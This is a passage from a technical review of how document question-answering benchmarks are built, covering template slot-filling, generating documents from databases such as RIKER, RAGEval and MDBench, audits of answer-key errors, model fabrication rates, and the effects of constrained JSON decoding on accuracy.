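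The resulting 4,780 questions draw on an average of 409 entities each. Lin states that computing answers this way "eliminates hallucination risks". That is true of the arithmetic, but the query runs on the table, not on the Wikipedia pages. If Mistral-7B puts a fellow at the wrong university, the database will return a wrong count. At a 1% error rate, a column of 409 entries has a more than 98% chance of containing at least one error. Many of these errors would not affect a question about the largest value, but a count or a sum is much more sensitive. Lin does not measure the table's accuracy. Reviewers rejected 21% of the draft questions, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate the remaining answers are.

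Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CorpusQA*, build the table more carefully. Their questions cover whole collections of financial, educational and property documents, for example which companies have higher basic than diluted earnings per share. Three models from different companies extract each value several times, and the program accepts a value only if a clear majority of the results agree. If any field lacks a clear majority, the program discards the whole document.

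People then checked 1,000 records from each of the two parts of the collection where models had extracted the data. They agreed with the models on 94.13% of the English education data and 98.97% of the Chinese financial data. A second group reviewed the disagreements and found the models' answers correct every time. This is the best evidence for model-filled slots, and it also shows that the first reviewers made mistakes. But the second group looked only at disagreements, so any error shared by the models and the first reviewers would have gone unnoticed. The "30 April" mistake could easily be such an error, because it looks right to a hurried reader too.

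Even a very low error rate matters when one question covers many documents. If a check of 1,000 records finds no errors, the true error rate could still be up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a table built from 100 documents would have a 26% chance of containing at least one faulty record. The vote also excludes documents on which the models disagree, and these are probably among the hardest to read.

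Two other steps in CorpusQA still depend on a language model. One model rewords the hand-written templates to add variety, and another translates each question into SQL. If the query differs slightly in meaning from the question, the answer can be wrong even when the table is correct. Lu and colleagues describe their answers as 100% accurate, but they checked only the extracted values.

### SDABench: recomputing answers from data

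*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) introduces SDABench, a benchmark that tests how well models analyse scientific data. It attaches a tested procedure to each template, which avoids the translation into SQL. The questions are about tables of measurements, so no model has to extract values from prose.

Language models create the questions in four steps. The Taxonomist sorts an existing question by subject and type of analysis, and identifies the columns needed to answer it. The Extractor replaces the question's specific terms with typed blanks. For example, a question about the correlation between soil moisture and stomatal conductance (how readily a leaf exchanges gas) becomes "Is there a significant correlation between {variable_1} and {variable_2}?" The Generator fills the blanks with suitable columns from another dataset. The Verifier rejects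 questions with unfilled blanks, mismatched columns, logical contradictions or wording that gives away the answer.

The answer comes from a separate procedure:

```
answer = f(D, p)
```

Here f is the code written for that template, D is the dataset, and p is the list of values in the blanks. For the correlation question, f would run the statistical test on the two columns named in p. Because the question and the calculation use the same p, the columns analysed are always the ones named in the question. The same code helps to produce wrong options for multiple-choice questions, for example by swapping two variables or changing one parameter. These options resemble mistakes that someone might make in the analysis.

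The team still discarded 779 candidates for problems such as unclear variables or ambiguous wording. It then audited all 307 templates, their code and 2,000 sampled items, corrected 11 minor issues and removed another 324 unreliable cases. Finally, it dropped 86 multiple-choice cases with more than one correct or nearly correct option, leaving 6,758 items. These removals show that typed blanks and tested code don't prevent ambiguous questions, but they don't give an error rate for the finished test.

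A fault in a template's code affects every item made from that template, so it does more damage than an isolated mistake. But the builder can correct the code once and recompute all the answers, whereas with freely written items someone would have to find and rewrite each faulty answer.

### Correct arithmetic on wrong values

MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, shows that this method can produce many wrong answers when its steps are unreliable. GPT-3.5 matched patient descriptions to questions about 55 medical scores and formulas. GPT-4 then extracted the values for each calculation, such as age, symptoms and laboratory results, and scripts computed the answers. The audit in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* found that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute.

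The auditors found three kinds of error. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a value impossible in a human body. In another, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures a patient's level of consciousness, counted one component twice. The third kind came from questions that did not fit the patient, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to someone whose blood sugar was low. A strict empty-slot rule would stop some questions that lack a necessary value, but not this one, because the patient has a blood sugar value. The template would also need to require that the value be high.

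The 27% is an estimate, because the auditors obtained it by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recompute the answers five times. Doctors who then worked through 50 of the most disputed questions agreed with 10 of the original answers and 37 of the recomputed ones. This supports the audit's finding that the original answers contain errors, but not its exact figure. Four leading models from early 2026 scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original answers than against the revised ones.

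MedCalc used older models, and a current one would probably misread fewer patient notes, but more accurate reading would not have corrected the Glasgow script.

### No direct comparison with free writing

None of these projects measured whether its method produces fewer wrong answers than letting a model write freely about the same documents.

| Test | Source of the values | Source of the answer | What the builders or auditors measured |
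|---|---|---|---|
| K2Q | Human annotations | Copied value, or yes or no | 5.52% of sampled questions faulty |
| MEBench | Mistral-7B | Database query | 21% of questions rejected |
| CorpusQA | Vote among three models, or structured data | Database query | No errors confirmed in 2,000 extracted records |
| SDABench | Columns of a dataset | Code for each template | 1,189 cases removed in three rounds |
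| MedCalc | GPT-4 | Code for each formula | At least 27% of answers probably wrong or impossible |

No published study seems to have compared test questions made by filling slots in fixed templates with questions a model writes freely. Zmigrod and colleagues compared their questions with simpler templates and with questions written by people, but not with questions written by a model. Shi and colleagues cite weak grounding and unverifiable answers as reasons to avoid unconstrained generation, but they did not test it.

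Comparing error rates from separate projects doesn't settle the matter, because the documents, models and definitions of an error all differ, and some figures describe drafts while others describe finished tests. In Majurski and Matuszek's hand-checked sample of freely written items, 7.5% had a fault in the question or answer. *DisastQA* (2026), a test on disaster management, reports factual inaccuracies in 15–20% of its model-written drafts before people corrected them. Both rates fall between those of K2Q and MedCalc.

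The closest controlled experiment concerns database queries. Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, had the same model answer business questions under four conditions. In the first, it saw only the structure of the database. In the second, it also received relevant descriptions, and in the third, it received approved definitions of terms such as "service revenue". In the fourth, a program also checked each query against the definitions and the rules on which users may see which data, and sent back any query that broke one. Only the fourth condition produced no measured hallucinations. With the definitions alone, the model broke the access rules in 35–47% of questions.

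This suggests that enforcing a rule works better than including it in the prompt. The result is less informative about misread values, because the scoring program used the same checks as the system, so a query that had passed them was almost bound to score well. Pillai partly addressed this by repeating the experiment on real vehicle-safety data with answers written by hand. The system still made mistakes when it had to judge whether a term was undefined or a question needed clarifying. Recognising that "30 April" is not an appeal date requires similar judgment.

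A fair experiment comparing templates with free generation would need to control which facts the questions cover, as well as use the same model and documents. A free generator can choose the facts that a document states most clearly, while a template requires the same fact from every document, including those where it is hard to find. The template items could therefore contain more errors even if the model read equally well under both methods. The experimenters could specify which fact the free generator should ask about, and have people check the items without knowing which method produced them.

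### What the schema leaves out

The strongest objection to this approach is that the questions can only cover the fields chosen by whoever writes the schema, however accurately the model fills them in. The inspection schema above has no field for the type of business, so the test will never include a question about whether the inspectors visited a bakery or a hotel. A reviewer could check every item without noticing the omission, because it doesn't make any of them wrong.

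Experts disagree a lot about which fields matter. In *Schematize*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2026) asked seven Polish legal experts to list the questions that data from court judgments should answer. Three experts worked independently on each of three research topics (drug offences, medical errors and violations of personal rights), and each wrote questions until the topic seemed exhausted, about 29 on average. The study then used a judge model to compare the lists. On average, one expert's list covered 53.8% of another's questions, with little difference between the topics.

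If two of these experts each designed a test from the same judgments, nearly half of one expert's questions might have no counterpart in the other's test. Both tests could have perfect answer keys and still measure different things. The figure is only a rough guide, because the lists varied in length and a short list cannot cover a long one completely. The researchers also did not compare the judge model's individual decisions with those of people. Finally, the experts were planning legal research, and test builders with a narrower aim might agree more.

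A model can help find missing fields. Sawczyn and colleagues built a system that asks the researcher clarifying questions, drafts a schema, criticises it, and tries it on real judgments. With GPT-5.4, its schemas covered 79.4% of the experts' questions on average, compared with 36.3% for a schema from a single prompt. Adding a fixed set of clarifying questions and answers to the single prompt raised coverage to 64.3%. Much of the improvement therefore came from finding out what the researcher wanted. The full process cost about $3.79 per topic, which is very little compared with the hours people spend on an answer key.

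The process can also remove useful fields. When the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano revised its schema for drug offences, coverage fell to 1.9%. The model seems to have dropped fields that were not relevant to the judgment it was reading. Coverage measures only whether the schema has a field for a question, not whether a model can fill it correctly.

A builder could also find gaps in the templates by having a model write questions freely about a sample of the documents, then looking for those that no template covers. For example, a question about the tenant's duty to water the landlord's roses would show that the lease schema has no field for garden duties. People could then decide whether to add that field, and the final answers would still come from checked values.

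Fixed wording is a smaller limitation. Zmigrod and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, on different sets of questions and measured its perplexity on questions that people had written about documents, where lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity was 928.5 after training on the single simple template, 228.6 after training on K2Q's varied templates, and 35.9 after training on another set of human questions, so even carefully written templates were far from the way people ask questions.

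Having a model reword the templates, as Lu and colleagues do, adds variety but brings back some of the risk of free writing. Suppose the model changes "How much did the city fine Delmar Foods?" to "How much did Delmar Foods pay?" The new version sounds more natural, and the stored answer is still $2,400. But the notice reports that the city imposed the fine, not that the company paid it.

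## Writing the facts first and generating the documents from them

Free writing and slot filling both require a person or a model to find the answers by reading a document, which can lead to errors like the misread date in the Delmar Foods notice. A builder can avoid these errors by starting with the answers. If a database records that Delmar Foods filed no appeal, and a program writes the notice from that record, nobody has to work out from the text whether the company appealed.

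Writing the facts first is especially useful for questions that have no answer. The template method drops these questions because an empty slot may only mean that the reader missed the value. With an invented document, the builder knows which slots were left empty. If the builder gave Delmar Foods no appeal date, they can ask when the company appealed and mark any date in the reply as wrong.

Knowing exactly what the documents contain also helps explain failures. *RECTIFY* (2026) describes a tool for diagnosing and repairing RAG systems. Its developers use 30 short documents about 10 fictional companies and 100 questions, 16 of which have no answer. They know which documents contain the answers to the other 84, so they can tell whether a system failed to find the right passage or found it and used it badly.

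### How RIKER builds a test from a database

Roig calls this approach RIKER, short for Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating. A program first fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and amounts. For two leases, the records might look like this:

```
lease  landlord      tenant     rent  start       end         pet_deposit
1      Harbor Homes  Ana Ruiz   1850  2025-03-01  2026-02-28  null
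2      Harbor Homes  Ben Okoro  2100  2025-06-01  2026-05-31  300
```

The records also have to fit together. If a program generated 100 staff evaluations independently, it might give one department several managers or put the same person in two jobs. RIKER therefore draws names from shared pools. The sales agent who closed Ana Ruiz's lease can also be the author of a field report and the subject of a staff evaluation. This allows questions that combine documents, such as which manager wrote the most evaluations.

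The program then puts the values into document templates. It varies the tone, the order of the sections and the standard phrases, but no language model writes any of the text. The first lease would state a rent of $1,850 and have no clause about pets.

Database queries supply the answers. For the total monthly rent of all Harbor Homes leases, the query would be:

```
SELECT SUM(rent) FROM leases WHERE landlord = 'Harbor Homes'
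```

The result is 3950. About half of RIKER's questions concern a single document, 40% combine several, and 10% are probes, which have no answer. Some probes are about a person or company that appears in none of the documents. The program takes these names from the unused part of a pool, so they look as plausible as the others. Other probes are about something a particular document lacks, such as Ana Ruiz's pet deposit. The only correct reply to a probe is "unknown", "not applicable" or an equivalent.

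Each question specifies a reply format, and a program compares the reply with the answer key, ignoring differences in number formatting and list order. The program always gives the same reply the same score, while a judge model might score it differently each time.

The answer key can still be wrong if the query doesn't match the question. One RIKER question asks how many leases were active in the third quarter of 2024. If a lease ended on 1 July, the query may either count it or leave it out, and a model that makes the other choice loses a mark even if it read the documents correctly. Roig treats the answers as correct by construction and reports no separate audit of the queries. A single mistake in the queries could spoil many items, as with the code in SDABench.

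### Fabrication rates in 35 models

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) used RIKER to test 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The tests used 172 billion tokens. Each model received a collection of documents in its prompt. Every model was tested with collections of 32,000 tokens, and also with 128,000 and 200,000 if it could take that much text. Roig tried four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, and ran every combination eight times.

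In the table, "facts found" is the percentage of single-document questions answered correctly at 32,000 tokens. The other columns give the percentage of probes for which the model invented an answer. Every figure comes from the settings that gave the model its best result.

| Model | Facts found | Invented, 32,000 | Invented, 128,000 | Invented, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.72 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not tested |
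| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.47 | 3.37 | 12.43 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.64 | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.84 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.73 | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.18 | 49.50 | 56.67 | not tested |

The lowest fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens was 1.19%, and the median was about 25%. Only 11 of the 35 models were tested at 200,000 tokens, and GLM 4.5 was not among them. All 11 had rates above 10%, though the lowest was just above 10%. Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 had the same rate at 32,000 tokens but very different rates at 200,000, so a test on a short collection can badly mislead someone who plans to use a long one.

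These percentages cover only the probes. If 5% of a company's questions had no answer in its documents, a model with a 25% fabrication rate would invent answers to about 1.25% of all questions. The rates are best cases, because Roig chose the temperature for each model after seeing the results. A temperature above zero led to less fabrication in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, although zero is commonly recommended for factual work.

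Finding facts was a largely separate skill from not inventing them, as the first RIKER experiment had suggested. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found about the same share of facts, but Llama invented answers almost 15 times as often. The two skills were still somewhat related, since the seven models that invented least all found more than 91% of the facts. Llama 3.1 70B also invented more than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so size did not explain the difference. Roig suspects that resistance to fabrication depends mostly on training. A builder choosing a model to fill optional slots should therefore test it on documents where those slots are empty.

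Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses. None of the 35 models is Kamiwaza's own, so Roig has no obvious motive to favour one of them, but the advice that businesses should test models carefully suits a company in this market. Roig acknowledges that nobody has replicated the results with a different framework. The study covers only English documents and open-weight models available around the end of 2025, not GPT, Claude or Gemini. Roig promises to publish the documents, answer keys and raw replies, which would let others check the scoring.

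### When a language model writes the documents

RIKER's documents can vary only as much as the templates allow. A language model can write more natural documents, but it may leave out a fact or add one. *Beyond Tables* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the documents to support every fact in the database (completeness) and no other facts that would belong in it (exclusiveness) for the answer key to be sound.

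Suppose a model writes Ana Ruiz's lease and leaves out the $2,000 security deposit. A system that correctly reports no deposit will lose a mark. If the model adds a $300 pet deposit because many leases have one, a system that correctly reports it will lose a mark too.

Liang and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro to break a database into short statements and write a document from them, tagging each passage that expresses a statement. The model then checks that no statement is missing or distorted, rebuilds the database from the finished document, and compares it with the original. If the two databases differ, the model rewrites the document. Seven doctoral students in computer science also checked the resulting 203 documents, which average about 43,000 tokens.

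This procedure can catch both omissions and additions. But it brings back the extraction step as a check, and the same model writes the document and extracts the facts from it. If Gemini words a fact ambiguously, it may still extract the original fact, even though another reader could reasonably understand the sentence differently.

### RAGEval: a schema from real documents, facts from rules and a model

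Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RAGEval*, a paper they revised in 2025, describe a mixed method:

1. ChatGPT summarises sample documents from a field into a schema, and people edit it. The schema for court judgments has slots for the judges, the defendant, the crimes and the sentence.
2. Rules fill simple slots from lists of options, and a language model fills complex ones.
3. GPT-4o turns the completed schema into a document.
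4. GPT-4o writes questions and draft answers, guided by the completed schema.
5. A model finds the supporting passages in the document. The draft answer then gains any details it lacks and loses any claims without support.
6. A model divides the answer into key points, usually three to five, for marking.

The fifth step helps if GPT-4o departed from the schema when it wrote the document. But the final answer then depends again on a model reading a document correctly, so RAGEval loses part of the advantage of starting with the facts.

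Another problem appears in one of the published examples, an invented judgment in which a tax inspector takes bribes. A question asks how many instances of the offence she committed, and the stored answer is four. The supporting passages describe three particular bribes, of $50,000, $30,000 and $45,000, which add up to the $125,000 that the judgment gives for the year. The remaining instance, manipulating tax audits and reports, therefore looks like a description of the whole scheme rather than a separate instance.

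A database query might well have returned four too, because the completed schema lists the year-long scheme as a separate entry. The facts were fixed before the document was written, but they overlapped, so the count was already doubtful. Simple values such as rents and dates are much less likely to cause this problem.

A judge model uses the key points to mark long answers. It decides whether a reply covers each point, contradicts it or does neither. The shares of points in these three groups are the scores for completeness, hallucination and irrelevance, and they add up to 1. "Hallucination" here means only contradicting a key point, so a reply that covers every point and adds an invented fine that contradicts none of them gets a hallucination score of zero.

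Zhu and colleagues compared RAGEval with two simpler ways of generating documents, a zero-shot prompt that described only the scenario and a one-shot prompt that also included a sample document. People ranked the documents on safety (no sensitive information from the real world), clarity, conformity (resemblance to real documents) and richness. RAGEval's documents did better on all four criteria and came first in more than 85% of cases for safety, clarity and richness.

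All four criteria concern the documents, not errors in the answer key. In a separate check, eight reviewers scored 420 items from 0 to 5, and about 95% or more received a 4 or 5, both of which mean a correct answer. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that RAGEval reduces errors, because Zhu and colleagues did not run the same check on questions from a simpler method. They also acknowledge that the models may hallucinate despite the checks.

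### MDBench and StructText: documents from existing tables

A builder can also take the facts from an existing table. *MDBench* (Peper, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) starts with tables from Wikipedia and has GPT-4o edit them to make the questions harder. In one of the examples that guide the model, a table lists 200 showings in Turkey and 600 in Belgium, so Belgium has the most. Adding a row with 500 more showings in Turkey changes the answer to Turkey, with 700. GPT-4o then writes one document for each row, so a system has to combine several documents to find the total.

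GPT-4o also writes the answers, so it can get a sum wrong where a database query would not. To catch such errors, the program has GPT-4o answer each question under three conditions, with help from the original table and the list of edits. The program rejects the example if any of the three replies differs from the stored answer. Only about 32% of the generated examples passed this check and several others.

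One trained reviewer then judged 87% of the automatically checked examples valid. The finished test contains 300 examples that passed human review and 700 that passed only the automatic checks. If 13% of those 700 are faulty, the test has about 91 bad items, or 9% of the total. Starting from a table doesn't guarantee a correct answer key when a model edits the facts, writes the documents and works out the answers.

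Turning MDBench's edited tables into documents made the questions harder for GPT-4o, which answered 71.2% correctly from the tables and 60.0% from the documents. Peper and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the text. Some of it could also come from documents that blurred or omitted a value, although the filters should have removed most of these.

Kashyap, Shirai and colleagues at IBM Research looked for such losses directly in *StructText* (2025). They assume that turning data into text is easier for models than extracting data from text. They had Qwen2.5-72B write short reports from rows of US company filings and Wikidata tables, and Llama-3.3-70B rate the reports from 1 to 5. The ratings for avoiding hallucination were high (4.90 for the filings and 4.55 for the Wikidata tables), but those for coherence were much lower (3.28 and 3.53).

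A program also compared the numbers in the reports with those in the tables. For the filings, average recall was 0.924, so about 7.6% of the source numbers were missing from the text. Any question about a missing number would have an answer key that the document doesn't support. Some mismatches are errors by the checker. In one report, it counted "fiscal year 2024" as an extra date, although the phrase was correct. The check can also miss real errors because it looks only for the numbers, not what they refer to, so a report that swapped a company's revenue and net income would pass.

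The paper's illustration contains a larger mismatch. The table gives Apple's total assets as $36.33 billion, while the report generated from it gives $344.085 billion. This may just be a mistake in preparing the illustration.

Kashyap and colleagues recommend discarding reports that score poorly on the weakest measure, which was the precision of dates. With a threshold of 0.90, they kept just over half of the reports on company filings. Losing the rest is acceptable because a program can always generate more, but the reports that remain may be the simplest.

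### Whether invented documents resemble real ones

A system that reads invented leases perfectly may still fail on real ones. Roig acknowledges that RIKER's documents have no scanning errors, inconsistent formatting, contradictions between sources or specialist jargon. A real tenancy file might contain a crooked scan of the lease, an amendment that raises the rent from $1,850 to $1,900, and a later email that still gives the old amount.

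Roig replies that a system that can't find known facts in RIKER's clean, invented documents will also fail on real ones, though success on RIKER doesn't guarantee success on real documents. This is a reasonable argument for using RIKER to reject weak systems. The argument gives less support for using it to choose between two strong ones, because the system that does better on clean leases could be worse at reading scans.

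Doing well on such a test is not strictly necessary for a model to be useful. The longest collection in the first experiment had 637 documents of only three types, all in one prompt, and documents from the same templates are easy to confuse. A model that fails at 200,000 tokens could still work well for a company whose software first searches for the right lease and gives the model only three documents at a time.

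Roig also generated four collections of 128,000 tokens with the same settings and tested four models on each. The scores of the two best models varied by only 1.5 percentage points, so a builder could probably replace a leaked test with a new one. This small variation shows that the measurement is consistent, but all four collections came from the same templates, so it doesn't show that the documents are realistic.

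Builders can make invented documents messier. Liang and colleagues' program has a setting for noise, such as irrelevant background and stray page headers, and it imitates the style of real documents. They report that the results were indistinguishable from real ones. Even if the style is convincing, the facts may be tidier than real facts. A builder could put the rent amendment into the database with a rule that the latest signed document prevails, but only if the builder thinks of it. Roig cites a related criticism of simulations in general, that people need real-world data to know what to simulate.

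Unrealistic questions are a separate problem that real documents don't solve. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares questions generated for a university's assistant with questions from the university's students. The assistant uses real web pages and PDFs, but the two sets of questions barely overlapped in length (Cliff's delta was 0.917, where 1 means no overlap).

A law firm that wants to know how well a system reads the firm's contracts could start by testing models on invented ones. The firm would know for certain which clauses were absent, so it could rule out models that often make up clauses. It would then need a smaller set of real contracts, with answers that people had checked, to choose among the remaining models.

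## What forcing valid JSON does to the answers

In most of the methods described so far, a model writes its output as JSON, and one missing brace can prevent the next program from reading it. Some builders only ask for JSON in the prompt, while others also use software to enforce a schema as the model writes. Enforcement prevents nearly all formatting errors, but researchers disagree about whether it makes the answers worse.

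### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one, often simply the most probable. Constrained decoding filters the tokens before that choice. As Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, explains, the software first turns the schema into a state machine, which determines the tokens that may come next at each point. After `"monthly_rent":`, for example, a digit may follow but a letter may not. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

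```
new probability = old probability / total probability of all allowed tokens
```

Suppose a model is filling the rent slot for Ana Ruiz's lease, the schema requires a number, and only three tokens have a real chance of coming next:

| Next token | Answer it leads to | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | "$1,850", as text | 0.70 | 0 |
| `2` | 2000, the deposit | 0.18 | 0.60 |
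| `1` | 1850 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The two allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.30, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.30. Before the filter, the model had an 82% chance of giving the right amount in either notation. Afterwards it has a 40% chance, and software that always picks the most probable token will write 2000.

These numbers are invented, and the case is extreme. Enforcement changes little when the model would have followed the format anyway. For example, if the prompt explains that the rent must be a plain number, the model might give `1` a probability of 0.95, `2` a probability of 0.03 and the quotation mark 0.02. The filter would then raise the right answer's probability to about 0.97.

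The filter also looks only one token ahead. Suppose the schema for the Delmar Foods notice has a slot that allows only "appeal filed" or "none", and the model's most likely answer is "appeal not filed". The model gives "appeal" a probability of 0.60 and "none" 0.40. The filter allows both, so the software picks "appeal", the more likely of the two. The model then gives "not" a probability of 0.95 and "filed" 0.05, but the filter blocks "not", leaving only "filed". The finished record therefore contains "appeal filed", the opposite of the model's most likely answer.

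*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding in 2024 to correct this. The method compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. Here "appeal filed" has a probability of 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 and "none" has 0.40, so the corrected method would choose "none" about 93% of the time. Doing this exactly is impractical for real outputs, so working versions approximate it by sampling.

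### Valid JSON with wrong values

Asking for JSON changes the prompt, and enforcing it limits which tokens the software can pick. Neither gives the model new information about the document, so a builder has to check separately whether the values are correct.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) shows the difference between valid and correct output in tool calls, in which a model writes JSON to ask a program to run a function. Forcing valid JSON raised the share of valid calls by Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models already wrote valid calls every time, and forcing valid JSON left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%.

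*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the same gap in reading documents. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with an answer key. The texts were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 scanned documents that software had converted to text, and 115 meeting transcripts. Across all three sources, every model produced JSON that fitted the schema more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. The best score for correct values was 83.0% on Wikipedia text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meetings. In one meeting, the participants gave a product's target age as 15 to 35 years, and a model returned "25 to 35", which was wrong but still valid text for that field.

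Some of the "wrong" values are defensible because the scoring requires an exact match. "United States" gets no credit where the key has "American", and a correct list in a different order loses marks. The gap between valid JSON and correct values is real, but its size depends partly on these strict rules. The team also estimates that about 3% of the Wikipedia records had errors in the key before its final corrections.

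The main results come from models that had the schema only in the prompt. Singh and colleagues then enforced the schema for three models on the meeting transcripts. A reply that does not fit the schema scores zero on all its values, so the last two columns divide value accuracy by the share of valid replies to estimate how accurate the valid replies were.

| Model | Valid, prompt only | Valid, enforced | Values right, prompt only | Values right, enforced | Right within valid replies, prompt only | Right within valid replies, enforced |
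|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 20.7% | 21.4% |

Forcing valid JSON changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points, almost entirely because the number of valid replies changed. Accuracy within valid replies hardly moved. GPT-5.4 gave fewer valid replies, which is odd because enforcement should prevent invalid JSON. One possible cause is the 2,048-token limit, which could cut a reply off before its closing brace.

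Enforcement did less well in a larger comparison. In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) had models extract data from 995 invented office e-mails, such as requests for sick leave or equipment. The prompt, which included a schema and an example, was the same with and without enforcement. The table gives totals for all models.

| Outcome | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
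|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Missing values or fields | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |

Part of the rise in wrong values comes from how they are counted. A failed output has no values to mark, so any mistakes count only once enforcement makes it valid. But some previously correct records also became wrong. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the number of perfect records fell from 433 to 364. This matters for test builders because a wrong value ends up in the answer key, while a missing value only removes a question under the empty-slot rule described earlier.

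### The dispute over accuracy

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML. Stricter constraints caused larger losses, according to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) puts the losses at 10–30%, likely because enforcement can make a model write the answer field before it has finished reasoning. But Tam and colleagues found that JSON did about as well as free text, and sometimes better, on classification tasks such as DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset, according to tianpan.co's *Markdown Beats JSON* (2026).

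The software company dottxt replied in 2024 that the constrained and unconstrained tests had not been equivalent. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, also consider earlier comparisons weakly controlled. *Capacity, Not Format* reports that their causal analysis found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that enforcement normally helps. They prove that it cannot lower the probability of the correct answer under certain conditions. The prompt, the required format and the reasoning before the answer must stay the same, and the schema must permit the correct answer. For an answer of T tokens:

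```
P_enforced(correct) = P(correct) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT)
```

Each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step along the correct answer. No Z can be greater than 1, so dividing by them can only raise the correct answer's probability or leave it unchanged.

In the rent example, the probability of 1850 rises from 0.12 to 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40, as the proof requires. Earlier, the chance of the right amount appeared to fall from 0.82 to 0.40. Both calculations are correct. They differ because Nguyen and colleagues count "$1,850" as wrong for breaking the required format, while a person reading the reply would accept it.

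Their experiments use the same strict rule. One model, Gemma2-9B, scored 0% on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems mentioned earlier, when the prompt only asked for JSON, and 86.7% when valid JSON was enforced. The difference reflects formatting rather than arithmetic. Only 0.2% of the model's unconstrained replies passed the parser, which rejects JSON inside a Markdown code block even if the JSON itself is valid. Nguyen and colleagues defend this because the prompt did not allow a code block, but a developer could recover most such replies with a line of code.

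Verma reached almost the opposite conclusion with 200 questions from GSM8K. Asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −3.4 and +5.7 points. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The first run had produced a completely different result, with Qwen3-8B scoring only 27.2% in free text instead of about 92%. Verma found that the model's long reasoning had hit the token limit before it reached an answer, and repeated the test with reasoning mode turned off.

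The two studies are easier to reconcile if we separate parsing failures from arithmetic errors. The table's rows for parsed replies show the accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues report, divided by the share of replies in their study that passed the parser.

| Model and study | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Verma | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, Nguyen and colleagues, all replies | 56.7% | 90.9% |
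| Qwen3-8B, same study, parsed replies | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Verma | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Llama3-8B, Nguyen and colleagues, all replies | 42.1% | 71.8% |
| Llama3-8B, same study, parsed replies | 71.7% | 71.9% |

For both models, the large gain that Nguyen and colleagues report disappears when only the replies that parsed are counted. Enforcing valid JSON made the answers parseable but did not noticeably change their accuracy, so Verma's 25-point loss still needs an explanation.

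The schema is a plausible explanation. Nguyen and colleagues used a `reason` field followed by an `answer` field, so the model could work through the problem before answering. Verma's chapter does not show its schema. If that schema had only an answer field, enforcement would have stopped Llama from writing out steps, while a model that was only asked for JSON could still have written them before the JSON. This would fit the mechanism suggested for the losses Tam and colleagues found, but it can't be confirmed from the chapter. The Llama versions may also differ.

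### When the request itself lowers accuracy

Lee and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy to the prompt. They tested six open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, using JSON and three other formats. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. The request therefore lowered accuracy by about four points, and enforcement lowered it by less than two more. Their scoring accepted correct answers even if the format was broken, so enforcement could not raise scores just by fixing the format.

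Some effects were larger than the average. On the mathematics problems, asking for JSON lowered scores by about 6.6 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 4.3. The effect of enforcement ranged from a small gain for two models to a loss of almost 11 points for SmolLM3-3B. This agrees with Verma's finding that the loss depends on the model, although none of these six models lost close to 25 points from enforcement on this task.

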